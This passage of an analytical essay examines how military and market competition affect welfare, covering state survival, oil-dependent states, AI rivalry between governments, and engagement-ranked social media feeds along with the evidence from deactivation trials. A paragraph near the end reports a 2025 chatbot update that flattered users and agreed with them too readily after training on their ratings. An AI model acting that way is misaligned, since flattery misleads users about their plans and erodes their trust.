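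But a foreign threat does not always unite a country. *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity* (2020) reports that 62% of the countries that had a serious military dispute with another state between 1946 and 2000 also had a civil war in that period. The share is lower for full-scale wars between states, and the overlap does not show which conflict caused the other. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* questions Tilly's account more directly. Its model suggests that leaders extract as much as they can whether or not they face a foreign enemy, because they also have rivals at home. In this model, external competition produces centralised states where states are densely packed and looser empires elsewhere.

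### How competition narrows choices

Allan Dafoe argues in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that military and economic competition limits which choices about technology last, although people in particular places and periods can often ban, tax or ignore a technology. A village can refuse a new plough, for example. But if the plough doubles harvests, nearby villages that adopt it may grow, buy the village's land or conquer it, and a few centuries later ploughs will be nearly everywhere in the region. Japan chose isolation and maintained it for generations, but that isolation ended once other countries had steam-powered warships.

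Dafoe's argument concerns which practices survive and does not settle whether they are good for people. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe address that question in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). They argue that competitive pressure strongly affects how far states support human flourishing, and that under it "what is effective becomes mandatory". They also write, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, that a technology that looks beneficial may lower well-being by making unequal societies more competitive.

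In a simple example, two countries have the same number of people. One leaves them free and collects a quarter of what they produce. The other forces them to work and takes two-thirds, but has to pay guards. Forced workers produce less, especially when a job requires skill and care. Each government spends what is left on its army.

| Economy | Free output | Free country's army budget | Forced output | Cost of guards | Coercive country's army budget |
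|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 100 | 25 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Skilled industry | 200 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 43 |
| Skilled industry with cheap surveillance | 200 | 50 | 80 | 2 | 51 |

The coercive country has the bigger army while both countries farm. The free country has the bigger army once both have skilled industry, but cheap surveillance gives the lead back to the coercive one. In both of the last two rows, free people keep 150 and forced workers keep about 27, so a small drop in the cost of guards can give the military advantage to the country whose people are much worse off. The numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends on how much more people produce when they are willing, how much of what they produce the government can collect, and how much it costs to make them obey.

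### When power needed people

Duvenaud thinks that for the last two or three centuries these conditions mostly favoured freedom in the West. He told Wiblin that democracy came from competitive pressure rather than moral progress, because schooling people and giving them a say in government made a country's army stronger and its economy more productive.

The British case seems to support him. In 1918, near the end of a war for which it had conscripted millions, Parliament gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19. The electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million. But women could vote only from the age of 30, although many who had made shells for the army were younger. Prussia fits the theory less well. It introduced general conscription in 1814, yet from 1849 until 1918 its electoral system gave a rich man's vote many times the weight of a poor man's.

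The evidence on schools is more systematic. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in *Education and Military Rivalry* (2019) that governments tended to invest heavily in primary schools when they faced a military rival. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), a study of Europe and Latin America, Agustina Paglayan argues that governments often expanded schooling after civil wars to teach children to obey. Governments can have both motives, and children taught to read so that they would become better soldiers could still use the skill to write to their families or find better work. Competition can therefore raise welfare even when governments aren't trying to.

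Rulers who needed people sometimes responded by taking away their freedom. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that Russian landlords turned peasants into serfs because workers were scarce. With plenty of open land, a free peasant could demand good terms or leave, so landlords persuaded the state to forbid leaving. In the 1930s the Soviet government took grain from the countryside to pay for industrialisation, and millions starved. This cruelty did not stop the state from surviving and winning the largest land war in history, against Germany, though economic historians still argue about whether a gentler policy would have built as much industry.

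Duvenaud's remark that life "can only get so bad when you're needed" is too optimistic as a general rule, because enslaved people were needed too. Being needed seems to have protected people when they could withhold what rulers needed from them. Dutch merchants could withhold their money, but serfs had no legal way to leave. Conscripts were somewhere in between, since a government can force men into uniform more easily than it can make them fight well.

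### States that live on oil

Governments that get most of their money from oil are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they rely on rent from a resource instead of taxes on what people produce. If a government's dependence on its citizens protects them, people in these countries should have less political influence and perhaps worse lives.

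Michael Ross found evidence for the first prediction in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that exported more oil tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He suggested three reasons. Oil lets a government keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less cause to demand a say. It also pays for police and soldiers. Finally, it can bring wealth without the education and specialised jobs that often help people to organise.

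Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo doubted that oil caused authoritarianism. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, and a country with weak institutions may depend on oil because few other industries can succeed. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark cannot distinguish these explanations from an effect of oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from as far back as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income rose. In general, countries did not, and some estimates showed them becoming slightly more democratic.

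Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They argued that until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries, leaving rulers less to spend on patronage or police. Then many governments nationalised the industry. Reanalysing Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil did hinder democracy after nationalisation. The reply is convincing because it explains both results, but it leaves only a few decades of evidence, and researchers chose where to divide the period after seeing earlier findings.

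On this evidence, oil probably helps dictators stay in power but does not bring down established democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil in its waters in 1969, and it still is. If AI ends a government's dependence on income taxes, people who already have strong political rights may similarly be able to keep them.

All these studies measure democracy, which is not the same as welfare. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, go further and claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The United Nations' *Human Development Report 2010* compared 135 countries on health, schooling and income, and ranked Oman first and Saudi Arabia fifth for improvement since 1970. Venezuela has fared much worse, and so have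 most people in Equatorial Guinea, even though oil gave that country a high average income.

Rulers who do not need taxes may still fear a revolt. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Gulf governments also need loyal citizens to staff their ministries and armies. Contrary to the theory, citizenship has protected people there better than economic usefulness has. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, migrants make up almost nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, yet they have far fewer rights than citizens, whose labour the economy needs much less.

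Even so, oil states are only a partial test of a country run by AI. They still need human soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, because none has yet been able to rely on automated forces. They also sell their oil to economies full of human workers.

### How rarely states die

The case for strong selection also depends on how often failure is fatal. Fazal's *State Death* (2007) reports that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. If half had disappeared at a steady rate between 1816 and 1945, the annual death rate would have been about 0.5%. By comparison, roughly 20% of the American factories that Foster and colleagues studied closed in five years, or about 4.4% a year. On these figures, states died about an eighth as often as factories, even when conquest was common.

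Fazal's earlier article, *State Death in the International System* (2004), found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. Location mattered more clearly. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first. Poland disappeared in the eighteenth century after three stronger neighbours divided it among themselves, and better schools or a fairer tax system might not have saved it.

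Fazal also found that violent state death almost stopped after 1945. She credits a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted and sometimes enforced. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Spruyt's small German states similarly survived because other governments treated them as legitimate.

Dan Altman's *Taking Territory* (2026), as New Books Network summarises it, shows that governments have still seized territory many times since 1945. Large conquests have become rarer, but small, targeted seizures continue. Douglas Lemke's data include groups that control territory without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the post-war norm against conquest seems to have reduced the rate at which these groups cease to exist more than it did for recognised states. The norm alone doesn't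 easily explain this, since it should protect recognised states most. Nuclear weapons and the falling value of land may also have made conquest less attractive.

The norm against conquest may now be weakening. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, recalls that Vladimir Putin described Ukraine as "not even a state" as early as 2008. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine an outlier because it aimed at a whole country, but warns that other powers may try conquest if Russia keeps some of the land and wins recognition for it.

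Since 1945, conquest has done little to select among states, and secure borders have given governments considerable freedom to choose between spending on health care and spending on weapons. Costa Rica has remained independent since abolishing its army in 1948. North Korea's government is still in power even though it let at least hundreds of thousands of people starve in the 1990s.

The part of Waltz's argument that survives depends mostly on fear and on states copying one another. A state can lose influence, trade or a strip of territory without dying, and its leaders may lose office. Leaders may also prepare for a conquest that is very unlikely. This pressure can lower welfare even if no state dies, because a government that overestimates the threat may sacrifice more than it needs to. But the pressure works through leaders' beliefs, so better information or a credible agreement can reduce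 it, which would not be true if conquest regularly removed cautious states.

Suppose that machines produce nearly everything, and one government spends a tenth of the output on its people while a rival spends nothing on its own. The first government has a tenth less to spend on weapons. It can keep this up indefinitely if neighbours respect borders, but it could not if AI gave the better-armed country a decisive advantage.

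### AI and the balance of power

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country's influence has historically depended on its wealth and population. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's power will depend more on how capable its AI is and how many advanced chips it has. Population would then matter less, which is the change that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine weapons that would upset the nuclear balance, such as sensors that reveal where submarines are hiding. A country that controlled a superintelligent AI, one far better than people at nearly all mental work, might gain what they call a "strategic monopoly" on power.

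Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect governments to wait for a rival's AI project to succeed. A government that feared the project could hack into its computers and sabotage the training, or bomb its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in it. They recommend clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities.

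If they are right, rivalry discourages governments from racing too far ahead, because doing so invites sabotage. This protects other governments, but only sometimes the public. A project that might escape human control threatens everyone, so sabotaging it could serve everyone's welfare. Rivals would have much less reason to act against a government that used AI only to watch and punish its own citizens. They would also have to judge when a project has become dangerous. A missile test is easy to see, but a new training method may be a few lines of code, so a government could attack too late or start a war over a harmless project.

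We can compare these predictions with what governments did in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July. Lawfare reported this in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A 2026 executive order had asked companies to let the government see their top models up to 30 days before release, but it explicitly imposed no licensing requirement.

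The government took its own industry's best products off the market for nearly three weeks, which it would hardly have done if it cared only about commercial leadership. A state can therefore restrain a leading AI company quickly when it wants to, whatever investors would prefer. But the withdrawal may have been meant to keep an advantage over foreign rivals rather than to benefit the public, since export controls exist mainly to keep useful technology away from those rivals. Either motive would produce the same order, and according to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework, which makes the motive harder to judge. A withdrawal also limits who can use a finished model without stopping anyone from training the next one.

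The talks between the United States and China are better evidence of restraint, because both sides would have to accept limits. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

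Between the two meetings, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but China may also want to keep an advantage. A government can sincerely discuss limits while guarding its technology. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons for decades while building new ones, and some of their treaties reduced the number of warheads.

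The promises differ in how hard they would be to keep. A channel for incidents weakens neither country, and both gain if it stops an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Keeping a human in every military decision may slow an army down, so each government would have a reason to cheat if it thought the other was cheating. A rule that binds both sides equally leaves their relative strength unchanged, but only if each can check that the other obeys. Inspectors can count nuclear missiles, but a drone that waits for an officer's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and neither government has announced a way to tell them apart.

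## Whether engagement tracks what users want

Social media is the usual example of competition that rewards harm. Companies compete for people's attention, and most platforms order posts by expected engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent. This competition serves people much as competition between bakeries does, provided they engage most with what they want to see. Otherwise, a platform can grow by showing them things they would rather not have seen.

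### Why platforms rank by engagement

Most large platforms are free to use and earn their money from advertisers. If a platform shows an advertisement every two minutes and earns half a cent for each, a user who stays for 30 minutes a day brings in about $27 a year, and one who stays for 40 minutes brings in about $37. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article drawing on internal company documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that selling attention accounted for nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in 2020.

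The argument that profit needs a willing buyer therefore applies to the advertiser. Someone who pays $4 for a loaf of bread shows that she expects it to be worth at least $4 to her, but ten minutes of scrolling shows only that a user didn't stop.

Even a company that wanted only to make its users happy would find engagement hard to ignore, because its platform records a huge number of clicks and very few opinions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that many platforms survey users about individual posts and offer buttons such as "show less". But users respond so rarely that their answers are harder to predict than their clicks, and engagement still has the most influence on how posts are ranked.

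### How a ranking system orders posts

When someone opens an app, the ranking system first collects posts that it could show her. For each post, it estimates the probability that she will take each of several actions, using records of what she and other people did before. It then multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

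score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first action, such as a like, and w₁ is its weight. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter used ten actions in April 2023, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that Twitter, now X, gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

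The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose the system has to rank a friend's holiday photo against a stranger's political rant, and a like always counts for 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts for 1 | Score if a comment counts for 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Political rant | 5% | 3% | 0.08 | 0.95 |

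The photo ranks first when comments and likes count equally, and the rant ranks first when a comment counts as much as 30 likes. The order switches when a comment counts as much as 7.5 likes. The user's chances of liking or commenting on each post are the same under both weightings, so "ranking by engagement" can describe two quite different feeds.

### Facebook's 2018 weights

In late 2017, people were liking, commenting and resharing less on Facebook. CNN's Rachel Metz reports that the company quickly drew up a plan to rank posts by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions", and launched it early the next year. Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, said in the public announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together*, that the feed would prioritize posts that start conversations.

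Hagey and Horwitz describe the point system Facebook used to measure its success. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, or a reshare without added text, earned five, and a message or a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that a reaction counted for more than a like because it suggested the post had made a greater emotional impression.

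Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as a sacrifice. He said research had shown that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The internal documents also show a commercial motive, since staff feared that people who interacted less would eventually leave. The two motives are compatible. One employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

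Time on Facebook did fall. The decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 showed that daily use had mostly improved. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Staff found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new system favoured.

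Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which received 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

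Facebook's own surveys are better evidence than the complaints, because the company had no reason to want a bad result. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic, which gave it a reason to complain, and the Polish figure is a party's own estimate. A Facebook spokesman replied that some political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, which is true but doesn't explain why users thought their feeds had deteriorated within months.

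In spring 2020, Facebook stopped giving extra weight to posts about health and civic issues that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares, after tests showed that this reduced false content. Staff wanted to extend the change to other subjects. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if it significantly reduced "meaningful social interactions", a measure Facebook had introduced partly to improve people's well-being.

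Facebook later cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each, according to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before. If so, the extra weight on anger had made the feed worse without benefiting the company.

### A model of users in two minds

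Even well-meaning managers could make similar mistakes, because what people do is ambiguous evidence of what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, so the host refills it. The guest may be delighted, or she may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

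In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, and the user then keeps scrolling without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides. It still wants more after each post with probability q, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) posts in total. Each of these gives the user an average value of v but takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere.

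When the reflective side has had enough, the user can't leave until a post fails to hook her impulsive side. On average this takes another p/(1 − p) posts, which give her nothing and still cost W each. Adding the two stages together gives:

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if it expects the net value to be negative. The table shows what happens as posts become harder to resist, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

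| p | Posts viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform's operators saw only the second column, they would think the platform was improving until the user suddenly quit. Suppose they instead made the posts more interesting, so that the user's reflective side wanted 20 of them (q = 0.95) and her impulsive side never interfered. She would view 20 posts and get a net value of 20. Session length alone can't distinguish this case from the fourth row, where she views 19 posts and gets almost no net value.

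Posts that are hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p, the net value increases from 10 to 11 as p goes from zero to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.93, where the user views the most posts, about 24. Engagement is a good guide to value until p reaches 0.5 and a bad one after that, so a platform that has done well by following engagement may not notice when value starts to fall.

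Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to help its users. In their model, the harm comes from treating what users do as proof of what they want, so replacing advertisements with subscriptions would not be enough to prevent it. A subscription service that recommended whatever kept people watching longest could make the same mistake.

The model also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the user's real ones. Someone who thinks the pleasure of idle scrolling counts for something would value the later posts more highly. Users in the model know roughly what a visit will be worth, so a platform can reduce that value to zero but no further. Real users may misjudge the value of a visit, or open the app as impulsively as they scroll. The model shows how more use can mean less value, but we need evidence from real feeds to know how often this happens.

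### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users about their feeds in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, one question was whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

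Overall, participants rated the ranking system's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological list, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. They rated the ranking system's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

Participants also judged the ranked tweets to express more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The ranked tweets were more likely to attack the other political side, and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Yet readers also reported feeling slightly happier, so the system seems to have favoured strong feelings in general as well as unpleasant ones.

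These participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and they were willing to install an extension for a study. The ranking system also influences the chronological list, because people often follow accounts it has shown them and authors learn to write what it promotes. If this made the tweets in both lists angrier, comparing the lists would understate the system's influence.

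Epstein and colleagues found a related gap among 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They asked participants how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used an AI model to identify the values expressed in posts. The average correlation between people's priorities and the values in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, where 1 would be an exact match. For the values that the ranking system made more prominent, it was −0.15, which means that the system tended to promote values that users cared less about. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans.

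Posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, while posts they replied to hardly fitted at all. People often reply to disagree, so a system that gives a reply many times the weight of a like may show them more of what annoyed them. But only about 65 of the 961 actions that Epstein and colleagues analysed (6.8%) were replies, so this explanation needs a larger test. A person's values are also not the same as her taste in posts, since a nurse who cares about helping others may want to read about football after work.

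### Young adults as feed designers

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to each choose one of three fictional people, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and build an ideal feed for that person from 15 real Facebook posts. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook.

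The feeds that participants made resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. The similarity measure gives most weight to the top of each list, where participants tended to put trustworthy sources and the engagement feed had more provocative posts. Most participants preferred their own feeds. Four participants made feeds similar to the engagement feed, including one who explained that a company would want people to stay on its website as long as possible.

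This is limited evidence about what users want, because participants chose posts for an imaginary person and the engagement feed reflected what was popular with Facebook users in general. A real platform would have tailored its ranking to each user, which might have narrowed the gap.

Kim and colleagues also left out four people whose clicks matched their stated preferences. To find gaps between the two, they let people scroll through eight posts for a minute, then asked them to divide ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. Anyone who engaged with a low-quality post but gave that type one coin or less counted as having a gap. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so giving a post one coin hardly shows a strong wish to avoid it. The study is more useful for its interviews, in which participants explained how they traded entertainment against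 accuracy and balance.

### What happened when researchers changed the ranking

If platforms already rank posts in whatever way keeps people longest, any other ranking should reduce the time they spend. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 American presidential election. They recruited 9,386 people who used at least one of these sites on a computer, and randomly assigned them to keep their normal feeds or see one of five altered versions. A browser extension changed the feeds for up to six months.

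Two of the altered feeds promoted "bridging" posts, which showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of those feeds also demoted insults and outrage. The third replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. The fourth replaced some political posts with ones that an AI model predicted both parties' supporters would value, and the fifth added news from reliable sources.

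Stray and colleagues report that the altered feeds reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. These are changes of roughly 7 to 11%, since participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. The table shows how each feed changed daily use, in minutes, and an index of users' experiences, in standard deviations.

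| Altered feed | Facebook | X | Reddit | Experience index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More bridging posts | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| More bridging, less outrage | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Challenges to stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Posts for both parties | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| More news | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

The overall figures may not represent all five feeds, because they are almost identical to the results that Stray and colleagues give for the two bridging feeds combined. A simple average of the five rows gives an increase of only 0.13 minutes on X, and the feed for both parties clearly reduced time there. It is safer to conclude that some changes increased time on X than that better feeds generally do.

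Even that result means X had not found the ranking that kept these people longest. Its managers could have made the feed less hostile and increased use at the same time. They may have been aiming at something else, such as replies or time on phones, which the extension could not reach. On Facebook, by contrast, four of the five changes somewhat reduced the time people spent, as we would expect if the company had already tuned its ranking for use.

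The experiment did not test whether people preferred the new feeds. Stray and colleagues designed most of the feeds to reduce political hostility, and the feeds did reduce it slightly, narrowing the gap in warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 points out of 100. However, users' experiences got slightly worse overall on an index that asked whether they had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection or seen something that affected them badly. The decline came mainly from the two feeds that added news and challenges to stereotypes. Both increased time on X, which is another sign that time is a poor guide to experience. But the index combines all three sites, so the people who used X more may not be the ones who had worse experiences.

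### Whether to believe what people say

Much of this evidence depends on what people say they want, and they may say what sounds respectable. If that explains most of the gap between what people say they want and what they click on, platforms are right to trust the clicks.

The people Milli and colleagues surveyed don't seem to have been trying to sound respectable. The researchers built each person a feed from the ten tweets that person said they wanted most. These feeds were less angry than Twitter's, but they also contained fewer tweets from the person's political opponents. Almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the person's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People trying to impress a researcher would probably have claimed to want more opposing views and less abuse of any kind.

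Participants in Kim and colleagues' study did ask for balance. One put Fox News next to CNN so that the fictional reader would not see only one kind of content. Kim and colleagues used fictional readers so that people would be more candid, since nobody had to defend their own habits. This may have had the opposite effect, because people often recommend healthier habits than their own. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but asking people whether they want more posts like a particular one in their own feed seems less likely to produce respectable answers than asking what a good feed should contain.

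A better test is whether people return to a service that acts on their survey answers. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay. This suggests that the answers reflect at least some of what users want. The Facebook case points the other way, since more people visited each day while many said the feed was getting worse. They may have come back because someone had replied to them, even if they disliked the feed.

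Stated preferences are therefore biased but still informative. The gap between engagement and what users want also seems to depend on the subject and the action. Ranking by engagement did slightly better than a chronological list across all tweets, and likes and reposts fitted people's values reasonably well. Engagement did worst with politics and replies, where people often respond to what they dislike. A company could reduce the gap without giving up engagement data by changing a few weights, as Facebook eventually did with the angry reaction.

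### The same problem in chatbots

Chatbot developers also learn from users' reactions, and even deliberate feedback can mislead them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it scored well on standard tests and the users who tried it seemed to like it. A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than a click is, because the user is saying that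 the answer was good. But users usually rate an answer straight away, so a user may reward pleasant praise for her business plan before she learns whether the plan works.

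## Whether people are worse off for using engagement-driven platforms

A feed can show people posts they would rather not see and still benefit them overall. Someone might be tired of the arguments on Facebook but glad to have learned there that an old friend had moved back to town. To test whether a platform leaves its users better or worse off, researchers have paid some of them to stop using it and compared them with others who kept using it.

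These experiments test a platform as a whole. Someone who leaves Facebook loses the ranking system, the local groups and the birthday reminders all at once, so the results can't show how much of any harm comes from ranking posts by engagement.

### Four weeks without Facebook

Before the American midterm elections of November 2018, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). About 58% asked for less than $102. The researchers paid a random subset of these roughly 1,650 people $102 to deactivate and let the rest keep using Facebook. By visiting profile pages, they confirmed that more than 90% of those who took the money stayed away.

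People who left Facebook freed up about an hour a day. They also spent less time on other social media, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They followed the news less and did slightly worse on a quiz about it. Their political opinions became a little less partisan, and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by about 8%.

Their reported well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group past about four people in every hundred. In Allcott and colleagues' 2019 draft, average happiness rose by 0.12 from about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The draft also reports that the overall improvement was 25–40% as large as the effect of a typical psychological treatment, such as therapy or a self-help course. It matched the difference in well-being between people whose incomes differ by about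 $30,000, although the income comparison partly reflects how weakly income and happiness are related.

People paid to leave Facebook may guess what answers the researchers expect. When the researchers asked about mood in daily text messages instead of a long survey, they found no clear improvement. People's behavior afterwards is more persuasive. Nine weeks after the experiment ended, 5% of those who had left for a month were still off Facebook, compared with 2% of the others. A month after it ended, the group that had left reported using the app 12 minutes a day less, on average, than the comparison group. But among iPhone users who read the figure from their phone's records, the reduction was less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

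### The trials before the 2020 election

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran a much larger test before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked on it with independent academics whom it did not pay and whose results it could not block. The test included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform.

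In each experiment, the researchers offered a random 27% of people $150 to stay away for six weeks and offered the rest $25 to stay away for one week. Everyone therefore knew they were in a study about leaving social media, so any tendency to give the expected answer should have affected both groups. Afterwards, the researchers asked people how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

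| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Where a person from the exact middle would end up, out of 100 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Size compared with the average psychological treatment | 22% | 15% |
| Change in total time on phone apps | 9 minutes a day less | No clear change |

Averaged over the two platforms and three questions, the effect is the same size as if about four in every hundred people had said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result would pass the usual test for statistical significance on its own, but it doesn't after adjusting for the 61 outcomes the researchers had planned to examine.

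Seven earlier trials, including the one from 2018, had an average effect of 0.11. Most were small, and small trials tend to be published when their results are striking, so the newer figures are probably more accurate for people like these participants. But fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited completed the study. The trial also measured the effect of only five extra weeks away, during a tense election when the comparison group's mood got worse.

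The last row of the table shows that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The trial therefore compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing more than with a walk or an evening with friends. If several platforms did similar harm, removing one would have little measurable effect. A smaller trial by Noah Castelo and colleagues, published in 2025, blocked all internet access on people's phones for two weeks. Participants spent more time offline and reported larger improvements in mood, though the block removed far more than social media.

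The 2020 trials also give little support to the idea that these platforms made people more partisan. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, a companion paper from 2024, found that leaving the platforms had no significant effect on political polarization, trust in the election result or turnout. This conflicts somewhat with the 2018 trial. Five weeks may be too short to change long-held opinions, and people who leave Facebook still talk to friends who use it.

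### Why people ask so much to leave

In the 2018 study, the median user wanted $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the average was $180, although people who feel slightly better without it might be expected to leave for nothing. Users had a reason to name their true price. The researchers compared it with an amount they had already set, and if the user's price was lower, the user could receive the full amount for leaving. Someone whose true price is $50 therefore gains nothing by saying $80, because she would miss out on an offer of $65.

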